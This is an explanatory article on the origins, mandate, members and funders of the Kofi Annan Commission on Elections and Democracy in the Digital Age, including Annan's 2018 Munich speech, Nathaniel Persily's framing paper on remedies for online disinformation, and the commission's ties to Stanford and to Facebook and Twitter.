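# The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age: Founding, Mandate and Members

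## Why did Kofi Annan call for a commission on elections and technology?

The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age was a group of political leaders, technology experts and academics who studied how social media and other digital technologies were affecting elections. Kofi Annan, the former Secretary-General of the United Nations, announced it in February 2018 and died that August, before it had met. Its members published their final report in January 2020.

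Annan (1938–2018) led the UN from January 1997 to December 2006 and shared the 2001 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In 2007 he founded the Kofi Annan Foundation, a non-profit in Geneva, which he used as a base for mediating in conflicts and talking to politicians ahead of elections that looked likely to turn violent. He took up technology late in this work. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that supports elections and democracy, called it his "most recent engagement" in its *Statement on Kofi Annan, Democracy's Great Champion* (2018) and pointed to a speech he gave in Geneva in November 2017.

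### Kenya and the idea of electoral integrity

Annan used Kenya as his example when explaining why bad elections are dangerous. On 30 December 2007, President Mwai Kibaki was declared the winner of a second term. The opposition disputed the result, and violence broke out along ethnic lines. By late February 2008, more than 1,000 people had died and 300,000 had lost their homes, according to International Crisis Group's *Kenya in Crisis* (2008).

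The African Union sent a three-member panel chaired by Annan. According to the foundation's account, *The Kenya National Dialogue and Reconciliation*, formal talks between Kibaki and his rival, Raila Odinga, opened on 29 January, a week after the panel reached Nairobi. The two sides dealt with stopping the violence and with humanitarian aid within days, then spent more than three weeks on the political crisis. On 28 February they agreed to share power in a coalition government. Annan had decided early on that Kenya should not rerun the election, which he said would be "a bad decision, and bad decisions get people killed," in remarks summarised by the research service GSDRC.

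He concluded from this, in the foreword to a 2012 report, that where people cannot believe in an election, they have no peaceful way to change their government, and the risk of conflict rises. The report came from the earlier Global Commission on Elections, Democracy and Security (the 2012 commission), which the foundation and International IDEA set up together. The foundation's launch notice, *Global Commission on Elections, Democracy and Security launched* (2011), lists Annan as chairman and Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, as his deputy. The members included Madeleine Albright, the former US Secretary of State, and the economist Amartya Sen. Stephen Stedman of Stanford University led the research. The money came mainly from the 27 member states of International IDEA, with extra support from Australia, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the acknowledgements in the 2012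 commission's *Deepening democracy*.

Annan used the 2012 commission's definition of "electoral integrity" from then on. Under that definition, an election has integrity if it is based on universal suffrage and political equality, as set out in international standards, and if the people who prepare and run it are professional, impartial and transparent throughout the electoral cycle. The definition therefore covers much more than an honest count, including who may register, who can afford to campaign and whether the loser has reason to feel safe.

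The foundation's summary of the report, *Deepening Democracy* (2017), names five challenges:

- building the rule of law;
- creating competent and independent election management bodies, the public authorities that run elections;
- building habits of multiparty competition that protect losers as well as winners;
- removing barriers to participation;
- controlling political finance.

Social media is not on the list.

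The members also recommended a new international watchdog for electoral malpractice, modelled on Transparency International's work on corruption. In 2013 the foundation launched something less formal, the Electoral Integrity Initiative, a network of organisations and individuals backed by a panel of former heads of government and ministers. It picks a few countries where an election might turn violent and sends in people whom the politicians there will listen to. The foundation credits the Initiative with brokering the pre-election Abuja Accord, which helped power pass peacefully from Nigeria's sitting president to his main rival in 2015. The National Democratic Institute's *Ghana* (2016) reported that in January 2016 the Initiative sent two election experts to Accra, including the official who had run the Nigerian vote, to consult Ghana's election commission and parties.

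This quiet diplomacy assumes that the people who can wreck an election are in the country and willing to meet. By 2017 the foundation could see that this was no longer always true. Its 2017 annual review, *Supporting Democracy and Elections with Integrity*, lists new technologies and social media among the threats to elections and announces plans for a "new high-level commission" in 2018.

### The speech in Munich

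Annan made his case at the Technical University of Munich on Thursday 15 February 2018, the evening before the Munich Security Conference opened. The university's notice, *TUM Speakers Series with Kofi Annan and Eric Schmidt* (2018), and the student organisers' page, *Kofi Annan*, both give that date. More than 1,000 people came. The university had billed the talk as "Visions for Challenged Democracies". Annan belonged to The Elders, a group of retired statesmen, whose page *Elders at the Munich Security Conference 2018* gives the title as "Has information technology become a threat to democracy?", which is closer to the talk's content.

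Annan (2018) began by recalling how Twitter and Facebook had helped people organise against their rulers in Iran (2009), the Arab world (2011) and Ukraine (2013). Many observers at the time saw social media as a force for liberation. Authoritarian governments did too, and cracked down. Annan thought their fears were unfounded, because most of the uprisings failed for lack of political leadership and the older political and military organisations took charge again. The same governments then learned to use the internet themselves, hiring "armies of hackers and trolls".

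After mastering these tools at home, they used them against other countries. Annan cited allegations that Russia had covertly used social media to influence elections in Ukraine, France, Germany and the United States, and Facebook's estimate that Russian content had reached 126 million Americans, about 40% of the population. Russia had earlier accused the West of stirring up the "colour revolutions" in Georgia and Ukraine, and Annan quoted a study that counted 117 elections in which Russia or the United States had intervened, mostly during the Cold War.

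He then turned to places that the debate had largely ignored. In Jakarta's latest election for governor, inflammatory false stories on social media had mobilised sectarian loyalties and raised tension between communities. In Kenya, where Annan had mediated the crisis over a disputed election result ten years earlier, people had again used social media to set political and ethnic groups against each other, and there were allegations that hackers had got into the electoral commission's servers to change the result. Annan did not say that the allegations were true, but he argued that they did harm either way, because where facts are missing, "the mere possibility of manipulation fuels conspiracy theories", and people lose faith in the vote.

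Democracies also had problems of their own making. Annan described users drifting into "echo chambers", where like-minded people reinforce each other's prejudices, and argued that the resulting polarisation made it harder for leaders to compromise. The commission later returned to polarisation in its final report. He also said that false stories spread because they play on fear and rage, and that readers struggle to tell a fellow citizen's opinion from the output of a troll or an automated account. He cited no studies for these claims, which is forgivable in a speech to students, but it left the figure of 126 million as most of his hard evidence.

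### What the 126 million figure measures

Facebook gave this number in testimony to the US Congress in the autumn of 2017. It was an estimate of how many people *could have been* served the Russian posts over about two years. Colin Stretch, the company's general counsel, told a senator that Facebook had modelled the figure rather than counted it (Fortune, 2017). People who were served a post may not have read it or been influenced by it.

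The best measurement of the Russian campaign's effect concerns Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a panel of 1,496 Americans whom a polling firm had surveyed in April 2016, again shortly before the November election and once after it. The respondents had also shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect posts from the accounts each person followed and identify those from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the campaign. They could then check whether people with more of these posts in their feeds had changed their minds more than others.

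Their result on reach is similar to Facebook's. They estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one such post in their feeds in the eight months before the election, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for nearly all of it. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump, received the most posts from the Russian accounts.

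Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. They estimated that the vote shifted 0.18 percentage points *away* from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour. The top of that range is about the size of his winning margin in Wisconsin, so the vote estimate alone could not settle whether exposure changed the result. The researchers base their conclusion on all the evidence, including that exposure was small next to other political content, fell mostly on people who had already made up their minds, and was not followed by any change in opinion.

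The study is observational and covers only Twitter, whereas Annan's figure was for Facebook, which had about three and a half times as many American users. It leaves out the hacking and leaking of emails. It recorded what was in people's feeds but not what they looked at. Since 1% of the sample is about fifteen people, the estimates depend heavily on a few very exposed users. Posts distributed differently, in another election, might have had a different effect.

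Newer work does not support the stronger reading of the number either. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) restates the finding of no significant relationship. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a survey of the field, still treats 2016 as one of the best documented cases of large-scale manipulation, but it regards only the scale and severity of the *attempts* as confirmed.

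The 126 million figure is good evidence that Russia tried, but not that it succeeded. Annan's argument about suspicion holds up better. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which then fed doubts about whether the election was legitimate. They did not measure that effect, but Annan had said something similar about Kenya's servers. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, also described Russia's purpose in a similar way when he appeared with Annan at the security conference the next day. In remarks reported by the German broadcaster DW, he said that most of the activity Facebook had found predated even the primaries and that a lot of the content came after the election. The aim, he said, was "to create nihilism in the West around our institutions." If belief in manipulation does the damage, Annan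 added slightly to it by repeating a large and easily misread number to a thousand students.

### Laws, companies and a new commission

Annan thought the problem could be regulated. Printing, radio and television had all disrupted political systems, he argued, and even the most liberal democracies had gradually regulated them. He thought the obvious course was to hold social media to the same standards of transparency, accountability and tax. He cited the Honest Ads Act, a bill before the US Senate that would have extended the rules for print and broadcast advertising to social media. He also cited Germany's new Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, which he described as giving companies 24 hours to take down hate speech and fake news or face fines of up to €50 million.

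Annan called such measures useful but doubted they would be enough. Facebook's users were posting more than 500,000 comments a minute, which made policing difficult. Small and poor countries lack the influence to confront the companies as Germany had. Much of the data is held outside the country that wants to regulate it, so enforcement is difficult even for a willing government. New international norms might help, but Annan wondered whether countries with very different political systems could agree on what to restrict. Laws that are too strict also threaten free expression, a concern the German debate had already raised.

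That left the companies, which the public had once treated as heroes and now cast as villains. Annan thought neither attitude was helpful. He reasoned that a handful of firms controlling most of social media was a problem, but it also meant that persuading those firms could change conditions everywhere, including in countries whose own laws would never constrain them. In an article for Project Syndicate that month, he wrote that a few major players "hold our fate in their hands".

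This is the most contestable step in the argument, because it depends on the companies wanting to help. Annan believed that they increasingly did, and cited Facebook's promises to protect future elections and make its advertising more transparent, along with Google's promise to tackle fake news. He also mentioned that Facebook had agreed to hire a few thousand people to monitor content, and said it might need many more if other countries followed Germany's lead. This suggests that Germany's law was part of the reason Facebook agreed to hire them.

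Annan mentioned artificial intelligence in one sentence near the end of his speech, which runs to well over 1,500 words. He warned that social media might be only the start of a slide towards an Orwellian world. He said that phones and watches were filling with sensors that collected vast amounts of data, that artificial intelligence was advancing fast, and that together these developments meant Orwell's *1984* "may no longer be a work of fiction." He asked who would own the data and who would answer for its use, and said that some authoritarian governments were already using these developments to control their populations. He was discussing surveillance, and did not mention the use of AI to produce false content or sway voters. In the Project Syndicate article, AI appears only in the summary above the text.

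The two texts differ on the commission itself. In Munich, Annan said that the issues he was raising "were not even on the radar screen five years ago", and that he intended "to reconvene the commission" of 2012, this time with some of the masterminds of social media and information technology. The 2012 list of five challenges supports his remark about the issues. In the article, which The Japan Times (2018) reprinted on 19 February, he wrote that he would "convene a new commission", with political leaders as well as technologists. The article was right on this point, as the Kofi Annan Foundation, announcing the plan during the security conference, described a new initiative that would build on the 2012 report. It said that the commission's name and members would follow over the coming months.

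## What was the commission asked to do?

When Annan announced the commission in Munich, he did not give it a specific task. The Kofi Annan Foundation expected the members to work out how governments, companies and citizens could use new technology to serve democracy while limiting the risks, and to make recommendations to all three. This could have covered almost anything to do with politics and computers, so over the following months the foundation and its advisers narrowed it down, starting with what to leave out.

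### The Geneva meeting

Members of the Electoral Integrity Initiative met in Geneva in the spring of 2018, shortly before Annan travelled to California, to discuss what another commission on democracy in the digital age could add. Declan O'Brien, the foundation's project coordinator, described the meeting in *Elections and Democracy in a Digital Age*. Many others were already working on the subject, and the foundation had been talking to some of them since February. The EU had convened a panel on disinformation, the philanthropists Pierre Omidyar and Nicolas Berggruen were leading an initiative on social media and democracy, and the big technology companies had started their own efforts.

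The commission would look at the wider environment in which people vote. It would study how digital technology changes the way citizens take part in politics, whether unreliable news (or the belief that news is unreliable) corrupts elections, and how to make the use of technology more open and accountable. The members agreed that the commission should stay out of the administration of elections. Electronic voting machines raised serious problems, O'Brien wrote, but other organisations had worked on them for years and were better placed to continue. He named International IDEA, the National Democratic Institute, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems and the Carter Center, which had studied the difficulties the machines create for election observers.

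O'Brien also distinguished political competitors, who misuse technology to win, from actors who mainly want to discredit the election itself. The distinction matters in practice because a party that hopes to govern may have reason to sign a code of conduct or fear a fine, while a foreign government that wants to discredit the vote does not. O'Brien admitted that the groups overlap, since a candidate who expects to lose can attack the process to undermine the winner's legitimacy.

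He also warned against blaming technology for weaknesses in the political system around it. He thought false news and misleading advertisements would probably distort elections in the United States less if the country had stronger campaign finance rules. This is plausible for advertisements, but it is harder to see how finance rules would stop false stories that users pass on for free.

### Annan in California

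Annan went to Stanford in early May to recruit members and discuss his concerns. On 1 May he appeared there with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who asked whether he trusted companies like Facebook to regulate themselves. Annan replied that "some form of national regulation is necessary", according to The Stanford Daily's *Former UN Secretary General Kofi Annan talks illiberal democracies, election issues* (2018). He was particularly worried about privacy, and wanted the companies to help governments write rules that would protect the public's rights while letting the companies keep operating.

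Two days later Annan spoke to Facebook's staff. Chris Cox, the company's chief product officer, asked him how it could help protect elections. Annan told Facebook to look for societies where people were likely to put out "poisonous messages" and to monitor the language there. As trouble developed, it could send in a "rapid reaction group" to advise the electoral commission or others involved. David Ingram of Reuters reported the exchange in *Ex-U.N. chief Annan tells Facebook to move faster on hate speech*. Annan's own Initiative did something very similar in Nigeria and Ghana, using retired statesmen rather than Facebook's experts.

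Annan was thinking of Myanmar. He had chaired a commission that in 2017 advised the country's government to avoid excessive force, and nearly 700,000 Rohingya Muslims had since fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators had concluded that Facebook played a role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Annan asked whether someone could have disrupted the messages at some point, and Cox answered that Facebook was taking the matter "very seriously". The company had more than 7,500 people reviewing posts at the time but acknowledged being short-handed in some countries.

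Myanmar also shows a weakness in the proposal, because a team that advises the authorities can help only where the authorities want the messages to stop. The Kofi Annan Commission's *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020) later noted that government operatives there had themselves flooded Facebook with anti-Muslim rhetoric.

The following week Annan gave an interview to Nathan Gardels, the editor of The WorldPost, a publication of the Berggruen Institute and The Washington Post. He repeated the Facebook proposal and said that no single solution or actor could deal with the problem. He said politicians, technology leaders and citizens would have to work together to design the mix of regulatory, technological and educational arrangements needed to restore trust. He described social media as "a catalyst and booster" for polarisation, but named inequality and the aftermath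 of the financial crisis as the drivers of polarisation, and added that it was often just as present in traditional media. He thought newer democracies were more exposed to demagogues because they often lack strong institutions and a free press. He said his foundation would soon launch a commission to address these issues "in all democracies".

### The objectives and the guiding questions

By the autumn of 2018, the standard wording of the commission's mandate was to examine the "opportunities and challenges for electoral integrity" created by technological innovation. Stanford PACS's *The Program on Democracy and the Internet joins Kofi Annan Foundation Commission* quotes this wording in a notice dated 12 October 2018. Another Stanford announcement, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age*, called the mandate "expansive".

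The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age* divides the work into three objectives. The members were to identify the challenges that digital technologies and social media pose to electoral integrity around the world. They were to develop policies that address those challenges and use technology to benefit elections and political participation. They were also to plan a campaign to get their conclusions heard and debated. In her foreword to the final report, Laura Chinchilla, the former president of Costa Rica who chaired the commission, attributed the first two objectives to Annan himself.

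Five questions were to guide the discussions. In plain words, they were:

- Which features of digital technology harm or help democracy in ways that nothing else does?
- How can digital technology strengthen the conditions in which elections take place, and how can it undermine them?
- How can the use of technology in elections become transparent and accountable?
- What can the technology offer voters, especially young ones, to draw them into democratic life?
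- How does political money affect the use of digital campaign methods?

According to Chinchilla, Annan also asked the members to look at different continents, especially the democracies of the Global South. He had raised this concern in February, when he said that if the most technically advanced countries could not protect their elections, "one can only imagine the challenges" facing countries with less know-how. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a commission member and former president of Estonia, called the United States and Europe "easy targets" and said that the problem elsewhere was "not on people's radar screens".

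The instruction set the commission apart from most other initiatives, but it was hard to carry out. The members reported in 2020 that existing research was overwhelmingly about the United States and Europe, and that the platforms had shared little data on Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Persily's framing paper

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor and member of the commission, wrote *The Internet's Challenge to Democracy* (2019) to give the other members a common starting point. He tried to separate what the internet had changed from older problems that had moved online. He found six features that strained democracy: velocity, virality, anonymity, homophily, monopoly and a loss of sovereignty.

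Velocity matters because elections happen on a fixed date. A lie released the night before can reach a national audience before anyone rebuts it, and the correction rarely reaches the same people. Virality, the spread of a message from user to user, rewards what people want to pass on, which is often what angers or surprises them. Editors and producers also cared about popularity, but they had to guess at it and weighed it against other values. Anonymity protects dissidents, but it also lets foreign agents pose as local voters and automated accounts pose as people.

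Homophily is the tendency of like-minded people to gather. Persily made more cautious claims about echo chambers than Annan had. He wrote that the evidence gave at most mixed support to the idea that most people live in one. News made up only about 4% of the average Facebook user's feed. People's friends online were roughly as alike in their politics as their friends offline, and often less so, because old schoolmates and distant relatives bring other opinions. He was more concerned about the minority who seek out extreme groups, and about campaigns that use personal data to assemble a receptive audience for each message.

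Persily used "monopoly" to mean the power of Google and Facebook to decide what people see first. Their rules on hate speech or disinformation may govern more speech than the law does. He doubted that breaking up the companies would change this, since Google without YouTube would still rank the web's pages. As for sovereignty, democracies have long tried to keep foreign influence out of their campaigns, but this is difficult when anyone can post from abroad and the largest platforms are American.

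Persily also set out the counterargument. People blamed earlier media, from the printing press to television, for the political disruptions of their day, usually without cause. On this view, new media only reflect a society's ills. Polarisation was growing long before Facebook, and "hate speech is as old as speech". Persily accepted the history but argued that some features of the internet are new and do damage of their own. His argument is convincing on speed and anonymity, because an unknown pamphleteer could never reach a whole country overnight. It is less convincing on polarisation, where the commission conceded much of the counterargument. Its final report concluded that social media does not cause large-scale polarisation but does intensify it.

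### Seven kinds of remedy

Persily sorted the possible remedies into seven kinds and warned that most of them regulate speech in some way. An example, not taken from Persily, shows how they differ. Suppose that at eight on the evening before an election, an anonymous account falsely claims that the polling places in one district have moved, and thousands of people share the post within an hour.

The platform could remove the post or the account, which Persily calls *deletion*. Someone would first have to establish that the claim was false, and by then people would have copied it elsewhere. A 24-hour legal deadline, like the one in Germany's law, would expire after the polls had closed.

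*Demotion* leaves the post up but ranks it lower, so fewer people see it. Facebook demoted stories that fact-checkers had found false, which cut their reach by 80%. Demotion would not help voters who had already read the post.

Under *disclosure*, the platform tells users more about a message, such as who is behind it or whether fact-checkers dispute it. When Facebook put a "disputed" flag on false stories, more people engaged with them, and readers placed unwarranted trust in stories without a flag. A note that the account behind a message was opened only last week might make some voters suspicious, if they read it.

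*Delay* means slowing a story's spread. Persily described a proposal from the founder of Google News for software that would detect politically charged stories as they began to spread quickly and pause them until a person had reviewed them. The review should take a few hours. Delay suits election eve better than most of the other remedies because the pause begins before anyone knows whether the claim is true. For the same reason, it would also hold up a genuine warning that a flood had closed a polling station.

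With *dilution*, accurate information crowds out the false claim. The electoral commission could publish the right addresses, and Facebook could show them beside the post. Polling places suit this approach because a public body knows the correct answer. But voters have to trust the source. Persily thought that the Nordic countries, with their well-funded and independent public broadcasters, could respond this way, but that the United States was poorly placed to do so.

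*Deterrence* discourages lying by penalizing it. A prosecutor might charge the person behind an account, or a platform might cut off that person's advertising income, as Google and Facebook did after 2016 to Macedonian teenagers who had published pro-Trump fake news for money. Neither step would give voters misled about their polling station the correct location in time to vote. *Digital literacy*, teaching people to check what they read, takes even longer to work. Persily noted that its supporters usually concentrate on schools, although research suggested that older people were more likely to believe and spread false content.

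If the claim spreads through WhatsApp instead, the company cannot find it to delete, demote or label it, because WhatsApp encrypts its messages. The company can still limit group sizes and message forwarding, which is a crude form of delay, and the electoral commission can still publicise the right addresses. Persily reported that WhatsApp was the most popular messaging app in 104 countries and especially dominant in the developing world. His remedies were therefore weakest in many of the places where Annan most wanted the commission to look.

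The paper discusses artificial intelligence mainly as an emerging problem, in the form of "deep fakes", synthetic videos that viewers might mistake for real footage. Persily thought the greater danger was that people would stop trusting genuine video, which would let a politician dismiss an embarrassing recording as a fake. He wrote that most people in the industry were still more worried about ordinary doctored images. He also expected that governments could use software built to find dangerous speech to target their critics.

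### What the mandate left out

Legislators in Europe and Latin America told the commission's members that social media forced parliaments to react at once and left little room for deliberation. The members thought this deserved research but considered it outside their mandate. They also considered recommendations on how to prevent extreme polarisation outside their mandate, although they discussed economic inequality and electoral systems as possible causes. The commission therefore had little to propose about inequality, which Annan had put ahead of social media when he explained polarisation to Gardels.

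The objectives call for "policy measures" but leave open how far these should be laws and how far promises by the companies, the question Fukuyama had put to Annan. They give opportunities a prominent place, yet Persily's seven remedies all deal with harm, and none of the final report's thirteen recommendations is about getting young people to vote. Monopoly also became less prominent. Citing Persily, the final report lists velocity, virality, anonymity, homophily and "transnational reach" as the distinctive properties of the new technologies, but not the dominance of a few companies.

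The Kofi Annan Commission did not keep to its decision to stay away from voting machines. Its final report devoted several pages to the security of the systems that register voters and record and count votes, and called for a code of conduct for the companies that sell them. The guiding question about technology in elections was broad enough to include this subject, and O'Brien's distinction almost led to it, because someone who wants to discredit an election can attack the voting system itself. The members also noted that doubts about the equipment make it easy for losing politicians to blame it.

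## Who sat on the commission, and who paid for it?

The Kofi Annan Commission's final report lists twelve members, including Annan, who died five months before the first meeting. The other eleven did the work, led by Laura Chinchilla, and Annan kept the title of "convening chairman". The table gives the members' posts as of January 2020.

| Member | Country | Role | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
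| Kofi Annan | Ghana | Convening chairman | Former UN Secretary-General |
| Laura Chinchilla | Costa Rica | Chair | Former president; vice-president of the Club of Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government |
| Yves Leterme | Belgium | Vice-chair | Former prime minister; former secretary-general of International IDEA |
| Stephen Stedman | United States | Secretary-general | Political scientist at Stanford |
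| Noeleen Heyzer | Singapore | Member | Former head of the UN's economic and social commission for Asia and the Pacific |
| Toomas Hendrik Ilves | Estonia | Member | Former president; visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
| Ory Okolloh | Kenya | Member | Managing director for Africa at Luminate, a philanthropic organisation |
| Nathaniel Persily | United States | Member | Law professor at Stanford |
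| Megan Smith | United States | Member | Former US chief technology officer; head of the company Shift7 |
| Alex Stamos | United States | Member | Former chief security officer of Facebook; research professor at Stanford |
| William Sweeney | United States | Member | Former president of the International Foundation for Electoral Systems |
| Ernesto Zedillo | Mexico | Member | Former president; director of Yale's Center for the Study of Globalization |

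Four of the eleven members had led a country. Leterme and Sweeney had run organisations that help countries hold elections, and the Kofi Annan Foundation's *Members of the Commission*, an earlier version of the list, shows both still in those posts. O'Brien had wanted to leave the subject of voting machines to four organisations, including these two. Leterme and Sweeney's membership may help to explain why the commission took it up after all.

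In January 2008, Okolloh helped start Ushahidi, a website where Kenyans reported and mapped the violence that Annan had come to Nairobi to stop.

### Annan's part in recruiting

Annan went to Stanford in May 2018 to recruit for the commission, but the Freeman Spogli Institute says his foundation chose the four Stanford members. No public account shows which of the eleven members he picked himself.

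Annan knew some of the people on the commission. Zedillo had been his deputy on the 2012 commission, and both men are listed as members of the Global Commission on Drug Policy. Stedman had worked with Annan on and off since 2003. Stamos had spoken alongside him at the Munich Security Conference in February.

Stamos and Smith, a former Google vice-president, came closest to the technology masterminds Annan had hoped for. No member was working for a platform when the commission met.

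### Stedman and the Stanford secretariat

As secretary-general, Stedman oversaw the research and the writing of the final report. In her foreword, Chinchilla thanked him for also supervising the consultations and helping to draft the report. Because the other members met only occasionally, he probably had more influence on the text than his place on the list suggests.

Stedman was most likely chosen because he had done similar work for Annan before. According to his Stanford CISAC biography, *Stephen J. Stedman*, he was research director of a UN panel on threats to international security in 2003–04 and one of the main drafters of its report. The following year he became an Assistant Secretary-General and special adviser to Annan, charged with persuading governments to adopt the panel's recommendations. He then directed the 2012 commission. He later told the Freeman Spogli Institute that in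 that commission's work "we did not anticipate the role that social media would come to play", and the new job let him return to that subject.

He had a small staff. Laura Jakli, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, led a team of four researchers at Stanford. She and Samantha Bradshaw, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, contributed a good deal to drafting and revising. Bradshaw had already published research on how governments were responding to the misuse of social media, and the commission drew on it.

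Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet ran the commission's work, as Stanford PACS announced in October 2018. Persily directed the programme jointly with Fukuyama, who had questioned Annan on stage that May. Fukuyama also headed the research centre where Stedman was deputy director. Four of the eleven working members, Persily, Stedman, Stamos and Ilves, had posts or affiliations at Stanford, which housed the secretariat.

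### What Stamos, Persily and Ilves brought

Stamos led Facebook's investigation into the manipulation of the 2016 US vote and in April 2017 co-wrote the company's paper on it, *Information Operations and Facebook*. His Stanford Cyber Policy Center profile, *Alex Stamos*, describes the paper as the most thorough account of the problem by a major technology company.

CBS News, citing The New York Times, reported that Stamos had wanted Facebook to disclose more about Russian interference in 2017 and had met resistance from colleagues. Facebook's *New York Times Update* (2018), a response to later reporting by the newspaper, said that after the election nobody had discouraged him from looking into Russian activity, and that he had said so himself. Both accounts can be true, because a company can let its staff investigate and still argue with them about what to publish. The April 2017 paper did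 not name Russia in its text. Facebook said it had cited a US government report in a footnote because it thought the Director of National Intelligence was best placed to say who was responsible.

Persily had spent more than a year trying to get data from Facebook as co-chair of Social Science One, a project meant to give academics access to it while protecting users' privacy. The first dataset was to cover the web links that people shared on the platform. On 11 December 2019, about a month before the commission's final report, Persily, his co-chair Gary King and the project's European advisers announced that Facebook had still not released the full dataset. Researchers had received a "light" version of very limited scientific value and access to CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on public pages. The project's philanthropic funders had begun to withdraw. The signatories credited Facebook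 with being the first company to try such a partnership, but called the situation "untenable". The commission cited their statement as evidence that platforms often broke their promises to provide data, and asked governments to compel them to share it.

Ilves was president of Estonia from 2006 to 2016. Estonians have been able to vote online in parliamentary elections since 2007, the year a wave of cyberattacks hit the country's government, banks and newspapers. The Estonian presidency is largely ceremonial, so Ilves's role was more to represent the country than to run its digital services. Still, he was the only member who had been head of state of a country that relied so heavily on computers for its public services and faced cyberattacks.

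### A global remit and a Californian base

Despite Annan's request for a focus on the Global South, five of the eleven people who did the work were American and two were European. Two were Latin American, including Zedillo, who worked at Yale, one was from Africa and one was from Singapore. Nobody came from India, Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria, which together have hundreds of millions of voters.

The commission tried to make up for this by commissioning papers on Africa, Asia and Latin America and by consulting people in six countries outside Europe and the United States. Chinchilla and Zedillo had also governed countries in Latin America, and they were senior enough to be heard. But people who are consulted have less influence than members, because they do not decide what goes into the report. The members, whose own secretariat was a few miles from Facebook's headquarters, warned that content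 moderators in Silicon Valley do not necessarily have the cultural, political and religious knowledge to judge posts from the other side of the world.

This closeness had advantages, because the commission needed people who understood how platforms worked and could tell when a company's explanation was evasive, and Stanford had several. Persily told the Freeman Spogli Institute that he did not expect the members to agree on what the problem was or what to do about it, and thought that this would force them to build a consensus. The members' range of professions makes his prediction believable. But the membership had much of the same geographic imbalance that Annan had complained about.

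### The funders

The Kofi Annan Foundation lists six funding partners:

- the government of Austria;
- the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network of the financier George Soros;
- the United Nations Foundation, a private charity that supports the UN's work;
- the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, which backs young non-profit organisations;
- Facebook;
- Twitter.

The earlier list includes the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, but the acknowledgements in the final report instead name its co-founder, the venture capitalist William H. Draper III.

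According to the foundation, the funders had no say in the findings and recommendations, and none of them was a member. It argued that a mix of companies, governments, foundations and individuals would allow "constructive engagement" without compromising the commission's independence. The list of members shows no posts with a funder, although Stamos had left Facebook only in 2018. Readers have to take the foundation's word that the funders had no say in the findings. Neither safeguard covers looser ties, such as Persily's project, which needed Facebook's cooperation to succeed.

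Neither the foundation's list nor the acknowledgements give amounts, and the foundation's accounts do not show the commission's budget separately. *A Year of Transition*, its annual report (Anton, Brack and colleagues, 2020), puts the foundation's total spending in 2019 at CHF 3.92 million. Of this, CHF 1.855 million went on all its work on democracy and elections, including the commission and projects in Nigeria, Malaysia and Guinea.

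Companies provided CHF 672,000, or 17% of the foundation's income that year. Even if all of it came from Facebook and Twitter, it would have covered little more than a third of the foundation's spending on democracy and elections. This is only a rough guide to how much the commission depended on the two companies, because some of their money may have arrived in another year and the commission accounted for an unknown part of that spending. They could have paid for a much larger share of the commission's own costs. The foundation also had reason to value its donors. Its president, Alan Doss, wrote that funding fell between 2018 and 2019 because grants had expired before new ones arrived.

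### What the commission said about the companies

The companies' funding did not stop the Kofi Annan Commission from criticizing the large platforms. It accused them of letting hate speech and disinformation go viral, denying evidence that their products undermined democracy and abetted violence, and running "smear campaigns against critics". It also said they had "rushed their products into countries such as Myanmar, Sri Lanka, and Kenya" without considering how people would use them there, and had been "way too slow" to act once they knew the products could be deadly.

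The members did not say which smear campaigns they meant. A well-known case from the period involved two of their own funders. In November 2018 The New York Times reported that Facebook had used a public relations firm that singled out Soros and Open Society as a hidden force behind criticism of the company. Open Society's president, Patrick Gaspard, wrote to Facebook's chief operating officer that its "methods threaten the very values underpinning our democracy", according to Axios' *George Soros' foundations blast Facebook as threat to democracy* (2018).

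Elliot Schrage, Facebook's outgoing head of communications, then took responsibility for hiring the firm, Definers, according to *Outgoing Facebook exec takes fall for hiring opposition firm* (2018). In Facebook's *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (2018), he said the company had wanted a wider range of advisers in Washington after the 2016 election. If the commission's members had this case in mind, their accusation would have embarrassed one donor and suited another, so it is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The accusations about hate speech and violence are better evidence because they concern the companies' main business and because two of those companies were paying for the commission's work.

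Stedman was blunter in an interview after publication, Stanford CDDRL's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*. He attacked Facebook for letting American politicians run advertisements that "tell bald-faced lies" while hundreds of its employees worked to stop disinformation in Brazil and India. He said Facebook could either help raise American electoral politics "out of the sewer" or ensure that it drowned there.

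The commission made no recommendation about the size of the companies or the tax they paid, although Annan had raised both issues in Munich. It also concluded that social media had not caused large-scale polarisation, which was convenient for Facebook. A sceptic could suspect that funding influenced both decisions, but there are explanations unrelated to money. Persily had doubted in his framing paper that breaking up the companies would help, and the conclusion on polarisation rests on outside research showing that the trend began long before social media. No critic appears to have challenged the commission's funding or membership in print, though this may only mean that few people looked.

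The companies' control of data probably affected the findings more than their donations did. The Social Science One statement warned that researchers depend on the platforms for almost all their data, so their work "risks appearing compromised", however honest they are. The commission had the same problem with Google, which was not on its list of funders. It could not establish whether recommendations on YouTube, which Google owns, push people towards extremism, because Google had not given outside researchers access to the recommendation system.

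## How did the work continue after Annan's death, and what came of it?

Kofi Annan died on 18 August 2018, at 80. The members kept his questions and his broad outline of the problem, but he did not contribute to the consultations, findings or recommendations.

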